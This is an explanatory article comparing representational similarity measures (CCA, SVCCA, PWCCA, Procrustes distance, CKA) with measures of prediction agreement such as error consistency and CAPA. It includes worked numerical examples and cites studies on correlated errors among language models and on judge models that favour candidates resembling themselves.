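# Do representational similarity measures track functional agreement between neural networks?

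## What it means for two networks to agree

A neural network is a function built from layers. An input, such as a photograph, goes in as a list of numbers. The first layer turns that list into another list, the second layer does the same to the new list, and so on until the last layer gives an output, such as a score for each possible label. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. Training adjusts the constants inside the layers until the outputs are good. It usually doesn't directly constrain the activations in between, so two networks can reach the same accuracy with quite different activations.

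To compare the internal activity of two networks, researchers run the same inputs through both and record what one layer of each produces. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call this record a representation in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. It is a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. A thousand photographs and a layer of 512 units give a 1,000 by 512 matrix, and a second network with 768 units in the chosen layer gives a 1,000 by 768 matrix. Row 12 is the same photograph in both matrices, but the order of units is arbitrary, so unit 7 of one network has no special relation to unit 7 of the other. Researchers therefore can't simply subtract one matrix from the other. Representational similarity scores such as CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance ignore certain differences, including the order of the columns, and reduce the two matrices to a single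 number.

Column order matters when comparing outputs, since the column for "cat" represents the same class in both networks. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a score that ignores column order would be useless for outputs. If one network gave "cat" a probability of 1 for every picture and another gave "dog" a probability of 1 for every picture, the score would rate them as equivalent.

Researchers compare networks' internal representations because they learn so little from accuracy, and the practice is older than deep learning. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces it through three fields. Cognitive scientists want to know whether two people represent the world in the same way, and mostly have to infer the answer from behaviour. Their question goes back to Locke, who worried about whether two people have the same experience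 of colour. Neuroscientists compare recordings from humans and monkeys, or recordings and network layers, to find out which models best capture perception. Machine learning researchers have the easiest job, because they can read off every activation. They use similarity scores to study the effects of width, depth or the training objective, and whether a small "student" network has come to resemble the large one it learned from. The paper leaves open whether similar representations bring similar behaviour in any of the three fields.

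In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that networks with different objectives, training data and even kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, which they name after the ideal reality in Plato's allegory of the cave. As part of their evidence, they compared 78 vision models in pairs, counting how many of each photograph's nearest neighbours in one model's representation were also its nearest neighbours in the other's. Models that did well on more tasks overlapped more with each other. They also compared vision models given pictures with language models given captions of the same pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision models. They give several reasons to expect convergence, including that fewer representations work for many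 tasks than for a few, so broad training leaves fewer options, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution. If the hypothesis held in full, findings about the internals of one large model would largely apply to all of them.

Since then, the debate has mostly been about what converges. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues for a narrower "Aristotelian" version because, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) summarize in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the overlap between neighbour lists still grows with model size after calibration, while the growth in CKA largely disappears. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more relevant to agreement. The language models in that study had similar representations before the point of decision (a CKA of 0.875, where 1 is the maximum) and dissimilar ones after it (0.274), so models that represent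 a question similarly may still process it differently.

### Three meanings of "functional similarity"

The usual term for "doing the same thing" is functional similarity, but papers use it for at least three different properties, which causes much of the apparent disagreement between them.

One kind of agreement is **prediction agreement**, in which two networks give the same outputs on the same inputs. Klabunde and colleagues use the term this way, as do Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Measuring prediction agreement requires only the outputs, so it can be done even for commercial models whose internals are not public.

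Two networks can also agree in **task information**, meaning what a newly trained readout can recover about a label from each network's representation. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, count the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activations, among their "functional behaviors". Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define the idea exactly. Two representations Z1 and Z2 are functionally similar for a label Y when I(Z2; Y | Z1) = I(Z1; Y | Z2) = 0, which means that neither representation provides information about the label that the other lacks. They add that the networks' actual predictions need not be identical, because only perfect readouts, which extract all the available information, would have to agree.

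The remaining sense of agreement is **interchangeability**, which means that one network's activations can replace the other's, after a simple map, and the second network still works. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, look for "functional similarity" in this sense by joining the front of one network to the back of another. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, note that the notion of similarity depends on the exact definition.

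Two networks can match perfectly in task information and interchangeability yet never make the same prediction. Suppose we copy a network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, then swap the two output columns in the copy. The copy now answers "dog" whenever the original answers "cat", so prediction agreement is zero. Yet a probe recovers the true label equally well from the last hidden layer of either network, and the copy's activations can be fed into the original's output layer without a map. This example is contrived, but a milder form is fairly common, in which two networks have similar activations but their readouts place the boundary between classes slightly differently.

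Two networks can also make the same predictions while their hidden layers hold different information. Suppose that two networks give every picture the same "cat or dog" label, but the hidden layer of one retains some information about whether the picture was taken indoors, and the other network has discarded it. Their task information is equal for "cat or dog" and unequal for "indoors or outdoors", so a probe for the latter would work on the first network and fail on the second. Almudévar and Ortega's definition allows for this because it is always relative to a label. They also prove that if two representations hold the same information about a detailed label, such as a dog's breed, they hold the same information about any coarser label that follows from it, such as the species, but the converse does not hold.

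Almudévar and Ortega prove that task information and interchangeability coincide if the readouts are optimal, the map between the networks can be as complicated as necessary, and the swap works in both directions. A swap may work in only one direction. For example, a layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself is the required map, but its output usually cannot replace its input, because the layer has discarded information. Real readouts are imperfect and real experiments use simple maps, so in practice the two properties need separate tests.

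### Measuring prediction agreement

The crudest measure of agreement is the difference in accuracy. Two classifiers that each get 90% of a test set right have a difference of zero, even if they get different inputs wrong.

The disagreement rate is more informative. It is the share of inputs that the two networks label differently, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct labels. Its weakness is that accuracy limits its possible values. Klabunde and colleagues show that the rate can't be lower than the difference between the two error rates or higher than their sum. For two classifiers that are each 90% accurate, it can be anywhere from 0% to 20%. At 0% they give the same wrong answers on the same inputs, and at 20% they are never wrong on the same input. A disagreement rate of 6% is therefore almost a third of the way along the range for this pair, but it would be impossible for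 two classifiers that are each 99% accurate, because their maximum is 2%.

Both measures use only the label that each network ranks first. Most classifiers also give a probability for every label, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence compares these distributions. It is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. For each input, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the two distributions' Kullback-Leibler divergences from their average. Averaging over all inputs gives a score that is zero only when the networks' outputs are identical and is at most about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

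Goel and colleagues give two examples that the disagreement rate gets wrong. Two models that assign probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) to two options choose different answers, though their predictions are nearly identical and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is only about 0.0002. Two models that assign (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) choose the same answer, though one is nearly certain and the other is almost guessing, and their divergence is about 0.19. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does not adjust for accuracy, however, so two very good models will have a low divergence simply because both put most of their probability on correct answers.

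#### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with accuracy by asking how much overlap to expect from chance. They wanted to know whether image classifiers and people recognise objects by the same strategy. Their starting point is the observed overlap, the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. They compare it with the overlap that two independent classifiers of the same accuracy would show. If the accuracies are p1 and p2, the expected overlap is p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2). Error consistency is the excess over that figure, as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

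error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For the two classifiers with 90% accuracy, the expected overlap is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Suppose the task has two classes and the observed overlap is 94%. Then error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67, so the observed overlap is two thirds of the way from the expected overlap to complete overlap. Independent errors would give a value of 0, and errors on exactly the same inputs would give 1. If the two classifiers never erred on the same input, their overlap would be 80% and their error consistency only −0.11.

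Geirhos and colleagues caution that a high value would not prove a similar strategy, because similar errors are necessary for one but not sufficient. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, always return the same sorted list but get there by different steps.

A second limitation appears when a task has more than two classes, because error consistency only records whether each answer is right or wrong. In the example above, with an overlap of 94%, the two classifiers are both right on 87% of inputs and both wrong on 7%. With ten classes, they might give the same wrong answer on all of that 7%, or different wrong answers on all of it. The disagreement rate would be 6% in the first case and 13% in the second, but error consistency would be 0.67 in both.

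#### CAPA

Goel and colleagues designed CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to fix this for language models answering multiple-choice questions. It keeps the form of the formula but redefines both terms. The observed term is now the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. It is computed by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over questions. The expected term is the agreement expected if the two models were independent and each put its average probability on the correct option and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones.

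Run the same example through it, with four options per question and with each model putting all its probability on its chosen answer. The expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. If the models always share their wrong answers, CAPA is (0.94 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.68. If they never do, the observed agreement falls to 0.87 and CAPA to 0.30. Error consistency could not tell these two pairs apart. With only two options and all-or-nothing probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency. Goel and colleagues compare the measures on three counts:

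| Measure | Corrects for accuracy | Separates different wrong answers | Uses probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | no | yes | no |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | no | yes | yes |
| Error consistency | yes | no | no |
| CAPA | yes | yes | yes |

CAPA, which looks best in the table, falls when models are uncertain because it measures the chance that two random draws match. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, work through a case with three questions and three options where two models put 0.50 on the same top answer every time and differ only in how they rank the other two. CAPA is −0.128 for this pair, and the same arithmetic gives only +0.128 when either model is compared with itself. So a low CAPA between two uncertain models is weak evidence that they differ, and the measure is easiest to interpret when models are confident. *Inferred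 Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes a more direct approach. It samples five answers per question from each model and, among all pairings where at least one answer is wrong, counts those where both are wrong in the same way.

### Errors that grow alike

Goel and colleagues built CAPA to study what they call AI oversight, the use of language models to grade or train other language models. In one experiment, nine judge models graded free-text answers from 39 other models, the candidates, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam across many subjects. The judges had no access to the correct answers. The researchers computed the CAPA between each judge and each candidate from their answers to the same questions in multiple-choice form.

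Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation arises because good judges resemble good candidates, which deserve high marks. After controlling for the candidates' accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rated a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family 71% correct and a more capable Llama model 67% correct.

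A judge that shares a candidate's misconception marks it as right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern on a public leaderboard, where each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider, and underrated stronger ones, whose correct answers it marked as wrong. Changing the kind of judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors correlated across two different kinds of AI judge, even when the researchers moved to each vendor's higher tier.

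Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and computed the average CAPA between each model and the models from other developers in its group. Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more than 350 models and a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, compared with the 33% and 13% expected from random choice among the wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlated errors outside exams as well. Over 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical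 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

"Chance" in these calculations means picking evenly among the wrong options, but many exam questions contain one tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy there, below the best single model at 90.5%. Two networks that shared only a tendency to pick tempting options would get a positive CAPA. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained the trend and found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty, which helps but doesn't address tempting options directly. Whether shared errors come from the models or the questions hardly matters to anyone relying on several models to catch each other's mistakes, since the mistakes coincide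 either way, but it matters a great deal for inferring that the models are similar internally.

As models improve, their representations and their errors both seem to grow more alike. Goel and colleagues cite the Platonic hypothesis as a reason to look for more similar mistakes, and Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations might explain their results. Neither group tested this link, and overlapping training data could produce both trends without either causing the other.

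### Agreement on which inputs?

Every number so far depends on which inputs are used. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement on one set of inputs does not mean that two models agree in general. The inputs may just be easy, and models tend to differ more on data unlike their training data.

A classifier that relies on outlines and one that relies on surface texture could agree on an entire test set of ordinary photographs, because the cats in them have both the outline and the fur of a cat. If both were shown the outline of a bottle filled in with cat fur, the first would answer "bottle" and the second "cat". Geirhos and colleagues used images of this kind, along with line drawings and silhouettes, because people and networks both make too few errors on ordinary photographs to compare. Sixteen standard networks were more consistent with one another than people were with other people.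 Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero on the conflicting images and on the line drawings.

The same restriction applies to the representation matrix. Its rows correspond to the inputs the researcher chose, so a score computed on clean photographs describes the two networks only on clean photographs.

Translating the questions can change how much two language models agree. Mishra and colleagues computed CAPA for eight models on the same exam in 20 languages. Pairs of models agreed more in languages with plenty of written material, such as English, than in those with little, such as Amharic, and agreement had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of Wikipedia articles in the language. A model also generally agreed with itself across languages more than it agreed with other models in the same language.

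## How CCA, Procrustes distance and CKA compare activations

CCA, Procrustes distance and CKA all compare two tables of activations for the same inputs, X from a layer of the first network and Y from a layer of the second. Researchers first subtract each unit's mean activation over the inputs, because the next layer can easily cancel a constant offset.

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most of the common measures into two families. CCA and Procrustes distance fit a map between the units of the two networks and measure how well it fits. CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), a related, older method from neuroscience, compute how similar each input is to every other input within each network, then compare the two sets of similarities without matching units.

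Each measure also has invariances, which are changes to a representation that don't affect the score. Klabunde and colleagues arrange the usual ones in a hierarchy. The smallest class is reorderings of the units. Rotations, which here include reflections, contain every reordering and preserve all distances between inputs. Invertible linear maps contain every rotation but can also stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as they shrink none to zero. Uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same number, is a separate case.

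A measure can't distinguish two representations that differ only by a transformation it is invariant to, so choosing its invariances means deciding in advance which representations count as the same. Klabunde and colleagues give an example where even invariance to rotation is too permissive. Some word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) have interpretable axes, such as one running from "dark" to "bright", and rotating the embeddings destroys the meaning of each axis.

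### CCA and its two variants

Canonical correlation analysis starts by choosing one weight for each unit in the first network. Multiplying each unit's activation by its weight and adding up gives one number per input. A set of weights for the second network gives another list of numbers for the same inputs, and the two lists have some correlation. CCA finds the weights that make this correlation as high as possible and records it as ρ1. It then repeats the search, with the restriction that each new list must be uncorrelated with the earlier lists from the same network, until the smaller layer has no directions left. If that layer has p units, the outcome is p correlations between 0 and 1, in descending order. The simplest summary is their average:

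mean CCA = (ρ1 + ρ2 + … + ρp) / p

Software can compute CCA without searching for the weights. It replaces the columns of X with a set of uncorrelated columns of length one, Q_X, that can be combined to produce any column of X. It does the same for Y, and the correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions.) Replacing X with Q_X removes the scale of each direction in X, which is why CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map.

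*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) argued that similarity measures for neural networks should be invariant to invertible linear maps. If a layer has activations X and the next layer has weights W, the next layer receives XW. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix A and the weights by its inverse gives XAA⁻¹W, which equals XW. The network still computes the same function, so on this view a measure should treat the original and transformed activations as equivalent.

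Averaging causes a problem, however, because it counts every direction equally. Raghu and colleagues imagine a layer with 50 dimensions and two others with 200. Both of the larger layers contain the same 50 dimensions as the small one, but the remaining 150 are noise in one and useful in the other. CCA returns the same result for both comparisons, 50 correlations that all equal 1. To avoid this they proposed singular vector CCA, which discards the weakest directions first:

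SVCCA = mean CCA of X′ and Y′

Here X′ and Y′ keep only the highest-variance directions of X and Y, enough to explain 99% of the variance. Raghu and colleagues thought many of the low-variance directions were mostly noise, and they had some evidence that a network needs few directions. In an image classifier with a 512-unit layer, keeping only the top 25 directions found by SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as using the whole layer.

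A hard cut-off is crude, and Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced it with a weighted average. They had noticed that many CCA directions were still changing long after a network's performance had settled, and took those to be noise. Their projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations:

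PWCCA = (α1ρ1 + … + αpρp) / (α1 + … + αp), where αi = Σj |⟨hi, xj⟩|

In this formula, hᵢ is the i-th list that CCA produced from the first network, scaled to length one, xⱼ is the column of activations for unit j, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. In a synthetic test with a known mixture of shared signal and unshared noise, the plain mean fell sharply as the noise filled more dimensions, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA barely changed.

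Both variants give up some of CCA's invariance. SVCCA is invariant to an invertible map only if the map doesn't change which directions SVCCA keeps. PWCCA isn't even invariant to rotation, because its weights sum over individual units. Those weights also come from only one network, so comparing X with Y can give a different result from comparing Y with X.

Morcos and colleagues trained five image classifiers on correct labels and five on labels shuffled at random, with the same shuffle for all five, so the second group could only memorise. Every network fitted its training data almost perfectly, so networks in the same group gave nearly identical outputs on those images. Yet when compared using PWCCA, the later hidden layers of the memorising networks were much less alike than those of the networks trained on correct labels. The memorising networks were as far from one another as they were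 from the correctly trained group. Their outputs also diverged on new images, so in this case low similarity on the training images went with a real difference in behaviour that wasn't visible in the outputs on those images.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance allows less freedom. It asks how far apart the two tables remain after the best rotation of one onto the other:

Procrustes distance = the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations Q

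The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. There is an exact solution. Expanding the square gives three terms, and only one of them, which depends on the dot products between the units of X and the units of Y, changes with the rotation. The best rotation makes this term as large as it can be, namely the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Mathematicians call that sum the nuclear norm and write it ‖XᵀY‖*. Hence

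squared Procrustes distance = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

This version also works when the two layers have different numbers of units.

Without normalization, Procrustes distance is invariant to rotation but not to scaling, so doubling all of one network's activations would change it. Ding and colleagues follow the common practice of centring each table and dividing it by its Frobenius norm, which removes the effect of uniform scaling. The squared distance then runs from 0, for tables that a rotation makes identical, to 2, for tables with no linear correlation between them. Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance also obeys the triangle inequality (if two networks are each close to a third, they can't be very far from each other).

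Procrustes distance is old and simple, but the first papers on comparing neural networks gave it little attention. Neither Raghu and colleagues nor Morcos and colleagues mention it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which popularised CKA, covers it in an appendix, noting that other researchers had already used it to align word embeddings from different languages, where it worked better than CCA.

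CCA and Procrustes distance are closely related. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes a family of distances with a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much to equalise the variance of the activations across directions before rotating them into alignment. At 1, the variances are unchanged and the result is a Procrustes-type distance. At 0, all the variances are equal and the distance has the same invariance as CCA.

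### CKA and RSA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts with a table of similarities between inputs. Each entry is the sum of the unit-by-unit products of two inputs' activations, which is large and positive if the network represents the inputs alike and large and negative if it represents them in opposite ways. A thousand inputs give a 1,000 by 1,000 table, XXᵀ, regardless of the number of units. The second network gives a table of the same size, YYᵀ. Linear CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and measures the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which ranges from 0 to 1.

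Kornblith and colleagues point out that there is a shortcut that avoids the large tables, because multiplying XXᵀ and YYᵀ entry by entry and summing gives exactly ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of squared dot products between the units of the two networks. So

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Up to a constant, the numerator is HSIC, a statistic used to test whether two sets of variables are related. Dividing by the other two terms makes the score invariant to uniform scaling. The score is also invariant to rotation, because rotating the activations changes no dot product between inputs. It is not invariant to invertible maps in general. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs, such as one that drops off quickly with distance and so emphasises close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found that these mostly gave similar results to the linear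 version, which is the usual choice.

Neuroscientists had been comparing tables of this kind for years. They can't match a neuron in a monkey with a unit in a network, but they can show the same pictures to both. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they compute the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli, which shows which distinctions a brain region emphasises or plays down (Nili et al., 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). They then correlate the brain's table with a model's, often by rank. RSA and CKA typically give different numbers, but *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that they become equivalent once RSA includes a centring step.

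| Measure | Output for equivalent representations | Invariant to |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA | 1 | rotation, uniform scaling |
| PWCCA | 1 | uniform scaling, but not rotation |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | rotation (and uniform scaling after normalising) |
| Linear CKA | 1 | rotation, uniform scaling |

### The case for CKA

The best-known argument against CCA concerns layers with at least as many units as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure invariant to every invertible linear map is useless for such layers. Suppose X and Y each have n rows and the same number of columns, at least n, and that no row of either matrix is a linear combination of its other rows. Both can then be extended to square, invertible matrices by adding rows. One invertible linear map turns the first square matrix into the second, and so turns X into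 Y. The measure must therefore give X and Y the same score against any third representation, even if X comes from a trained network and Y is a table of random numbers.

Centring slightly lowers the number of units at which CCA gives perfect correlations regardless of what the networks have learned. With four inputs, a centred unit's activations must sum to zero, so only three of them can vary freely. Three linearly independent centred units can therefore be combined to produce any other centred unit, and two layers with three such units each will always have canonical correlations of 1, 1 and 1.

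This happens in real networks. In one of the paper's image classifiers, an early layer computes 96 numbers at each of 32 × 32 positions, which makes 98,304 units. CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs it learned from, has 50,000 training images, so even the entire training set would be too small to compare two such layers with CCA.

Kornblith and colleagues had a further objection, which applies however many inputs there are: applying an invertible map to a layer's activations can change how the network trains. This is true even though a later layer can undo the map, as Raghu and colleagues argued. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the directions in which the activations vary most, so a stretched copy of a layer would have led to a different network. How much the activations vary along each direction also carries information, because networks that differ only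 in random seed end up with similar high-variance directions, and therefore similar distances between images. Rotating the activations, by contrast, doesn't change the range of training outcomes, at least for networks that start from the usual random weights.

They supported this with a test on ten networks that had the same ten-layer architecture and were trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of one network, excluding the final outputs, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was in the same position. With nine layers to choose from, random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1%, SVCCA 9.9% and mean CCA 1.4%, even though they used the full training set, which helps CCA. HSIC, which is CKA without the scaling step, reached only 22.2%, so invariance to uniform scaling mattered a great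 deal in this test.

The result is less general than it looks. In an appendix, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and every measure passed. They used ten translation models with twelve sublayers each. Depending on where in the sublayer the activations came from, PWCCA was right 87% to 96% of the time and linear CKA 74% to 96%. These layers all have the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 word fragments, far more than the number of units. When inputs far outnumber units, much of the practical case against CCA no longer applies.

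The test also rests on the premise that networks differing only in seed are alike layer by layer, so a measure scores well if it identifies a layer's position in the architecture. This is a sensible check on a measure, but it doesn't involve the networks' outputs, so a measure could pass it perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether two networks give the same answers.

CKA also has a problem when there are more units than inputs, though a milder one. If X and Y are independent tables of random numbers with n rows (inputs) and p columns (units), their linear CKA is roughly p / (n + p). That is below 0.01 with 10,000 inputs and 64 units, but 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes an unbiased version that removes this inflation, so that a value near zero means no more agreement than chance. Klabunde and colleagues stress its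 importance when units outnumber inputs.

Whether a similarity measure should ignore even uniform scaling is open to dispute. Kornblith and colleagues simply expect it to. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes a measure related to CKA that keeps the scale, and tests both on recordings from several monkeys together with models. CKA was worse at ranking the pairs correctly by similarity, especially when there were few recordings.

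### A small signal on four inputs

Despite these disputes, CKA became one of the most widely used measures for comparing networks, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). A very small example is enough to show how far it can diverge from what two networks do. Take four inputs and three possible features, each already centred:

n1 = (10, 10, −10, −10)
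n2 = (10, −10, −10, 10)
s = (1, −1, 1, −1)

The features are uncorrelated, and the first two are ten times as large as the third. The correct label depends only on the sign of s. Network A has two units, one carrying n1 and the other s. Its readout uses the second unit, so it gets every label right. We compare it with two versions of a network B.

| Input | Label | A | B in case 1 | B in case 2 |
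|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | (10, 1) |
| 2 | − | (10, −1) | (10, 0) | (−10, −1) |
| 3 | + | (−10, 1) | (−10, 0) | (−10, 1) |
| 4 | − | (−10, −1) | (−10, 0) | (10, −1) |

In case 1, B carries n1 and has a dead unit that is always zero. Inputs 1 and 2 have opposite labels but exactly the same activations, and so do inputs 3 and 4. No readout can separate them, so B gets exactly two of the four right. In case 2, B carries n2 and s. It can use the same readout as A, and its predictions are identical to A's.

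In case 1, the similarities between inputs are almost the same in both networks. The first row of A's table XXᵀ is (101, 99, −99, −101), and the first row of B's is (100, 100, −100, −100). YᵀX has one non-zero entry, 400, so CKA is 160,000 / (400.02 × 400) = 0.99995. In case 2, the first row of B's table is (101, −101, −99, 99), which is nearly unrelated to A's. The only non-zero entry of YᵀX is the 4 that comes from s, so CKA is 16 / (400.02 × 400.02) = 0.0001. These scores are almost exactly the reverse of what they should be.

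| | Case 1: B has lost the label | Case 2: identical predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction agreement with A | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA (weights from A) | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, normalised | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99995 | 0.0001 |

Mean CCA is 0.5 in both cases because the networks share one direction out of two, and its value doesn't depend on which one. (This counts the dead unit as a correlation of zero. If B had only one unit, mean CCA in case 1 would be 1.) SVCCA does worse because n1 holds 400 of the 404 units of variance in A, or 99.01%, so the 99% cut-off removes s as noise, along with the information about the label.

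The scores differ because the measures differ in how heavily they weight each direction by its variance. Kornblith and colleagues show this exactly by writing CKA in terms of the principal directions of the two tables, which are the uncorrelated patterns over inputs that account for the most variance. Mean squared CCA adds up the squared overlap between every direction in X and every direction in Y. CKA adds up the same overlaps, each multiplied by the variance of both directions. If two networks shared both n1 and s, CCA would count the two features equally. The weight of n1 relative to s would be 10 to 1 in PWCCA, 100 to 1 in Procrustes distance, and 10,000 to 1 in the numerator of CKA. This is why Procrustes distance responds to the loss of s in case 1 about 200 times as strongly as CKA does, though most researchers would still consider 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2 a near-perfect match.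 Procrustes distance and CKA usually agree when similarity is high. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that a high linear CKA implies a high similarity on a scaled version of Procrustes.

A readout doesn't have to use any of these weights. It can multiply s by a thousand if necessary, and training will make it do so if s predicts the label.

Whether CCA or CKA gives the right answer depends on the label. If the label depended on the sign of n1 instead, the activations and every score in the table would stay the same. But B would agree with A on every input in case 1, and no linear readout could recover the label from B in case 2, so CKA would be right both times. Both measures are computed from activations alone, without information about which directions the readout uses, so each relies on an assumption about them. CKA in effect assumes that large directions matter most, while CCA assumes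 that all directions matter equally.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that CKA and CCA can both be understood as measuring how well the best linear readouts from the two networks agree, on average over many possible tasks. A high score is therefore evidence about a typical task, but the label someone cares about may be far from typical. In case 1, the readouts agree perfectly on any task that depends on n1, and agreement fails only on the task that depends on s.

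Storing the same feature differently can also change the score. Suppose a network carries n1 in one unit and s in a hundred identical units. It holds the same information as A, but s now accounts for half its variance, and its CKA with A is only 0.71. Irrelevant activity can have a similar effect to n2 in case 2. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers a representation that is a rotated copy of another plus strong random noise. If the original occupies k dimensions and there are P inputs, CKA can't be much larger than √(k/P), which is about 0.04 for 2 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. A readout that ignored the noisy directions would work equally well on both.

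The result that 25 of 512 directions nearly preserve accuracy supports CKA's assumption that large directions are the important ones in trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues also found that two CIFAR-10 classifiers with different seeds shared only about ten directions in their last hidden layer, mostly the largest ones, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. This would be expected if training on a label made the label's directions large. These results are much weaker evidence about anything the networks weren't trained to output. A property that a probe might look for, or a rare input that calls for unusual behaviour, can occupy a direction as small as s, and researchers have since altered trained networks along such directions to see which scores change.

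## When the score and the predictions come apart

Ding and colleagues tested the worry about small directions experimentally. They borrowed two requirements from statistics. A good measure should be sensitive, changing when a representation loses something that matters, and specific, barely changing when two representations differ in unimportant ways. They checked both requirements on a version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, with 12 layers of 768 units each.

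### Deleting components from BERT

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last-layer activations one by one, starting with those of smallest variance. Along the way, they trained new linear probes to classify sentences as positive or negative. With every component in place, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

To judge whether a change in a score was large enough to matter, they compared it with the distance between BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. They called a deletion detectable once the reduced representation was further from the original than one seed's representation was from another's.

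| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA rated the damaged representation as closer to the original than a second, undamaged BERT was until 97% of the 768 components had been removed, leaving about 23. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

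The gap comes from the different weights that the measures give to large and small directions, and a short calculation shows how wide it can be. The cut-down representation is just the original's k largest components, so if λ1, λ2, … λp are the variances of all the components in descending order, the scores between the two are:

linear CKA = √[(λ1² + … + λk²) / (λ1² + … + λp²)]

squared Procrustes distance, normalised = 2 − 2√[(λ1 + … + λk) / (λ1 + … + λp)]

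mean CCA = k / p

Suppose a representation has 768 principal components, and the variance of the kth is 1/k times that of the first. Keeping only the top 23 gives a CKA of 0.987 with the full representation, which looks like a near-perfect match. But the squared Procrustes distance is 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower means more similar, and mean CCA is 0.03.

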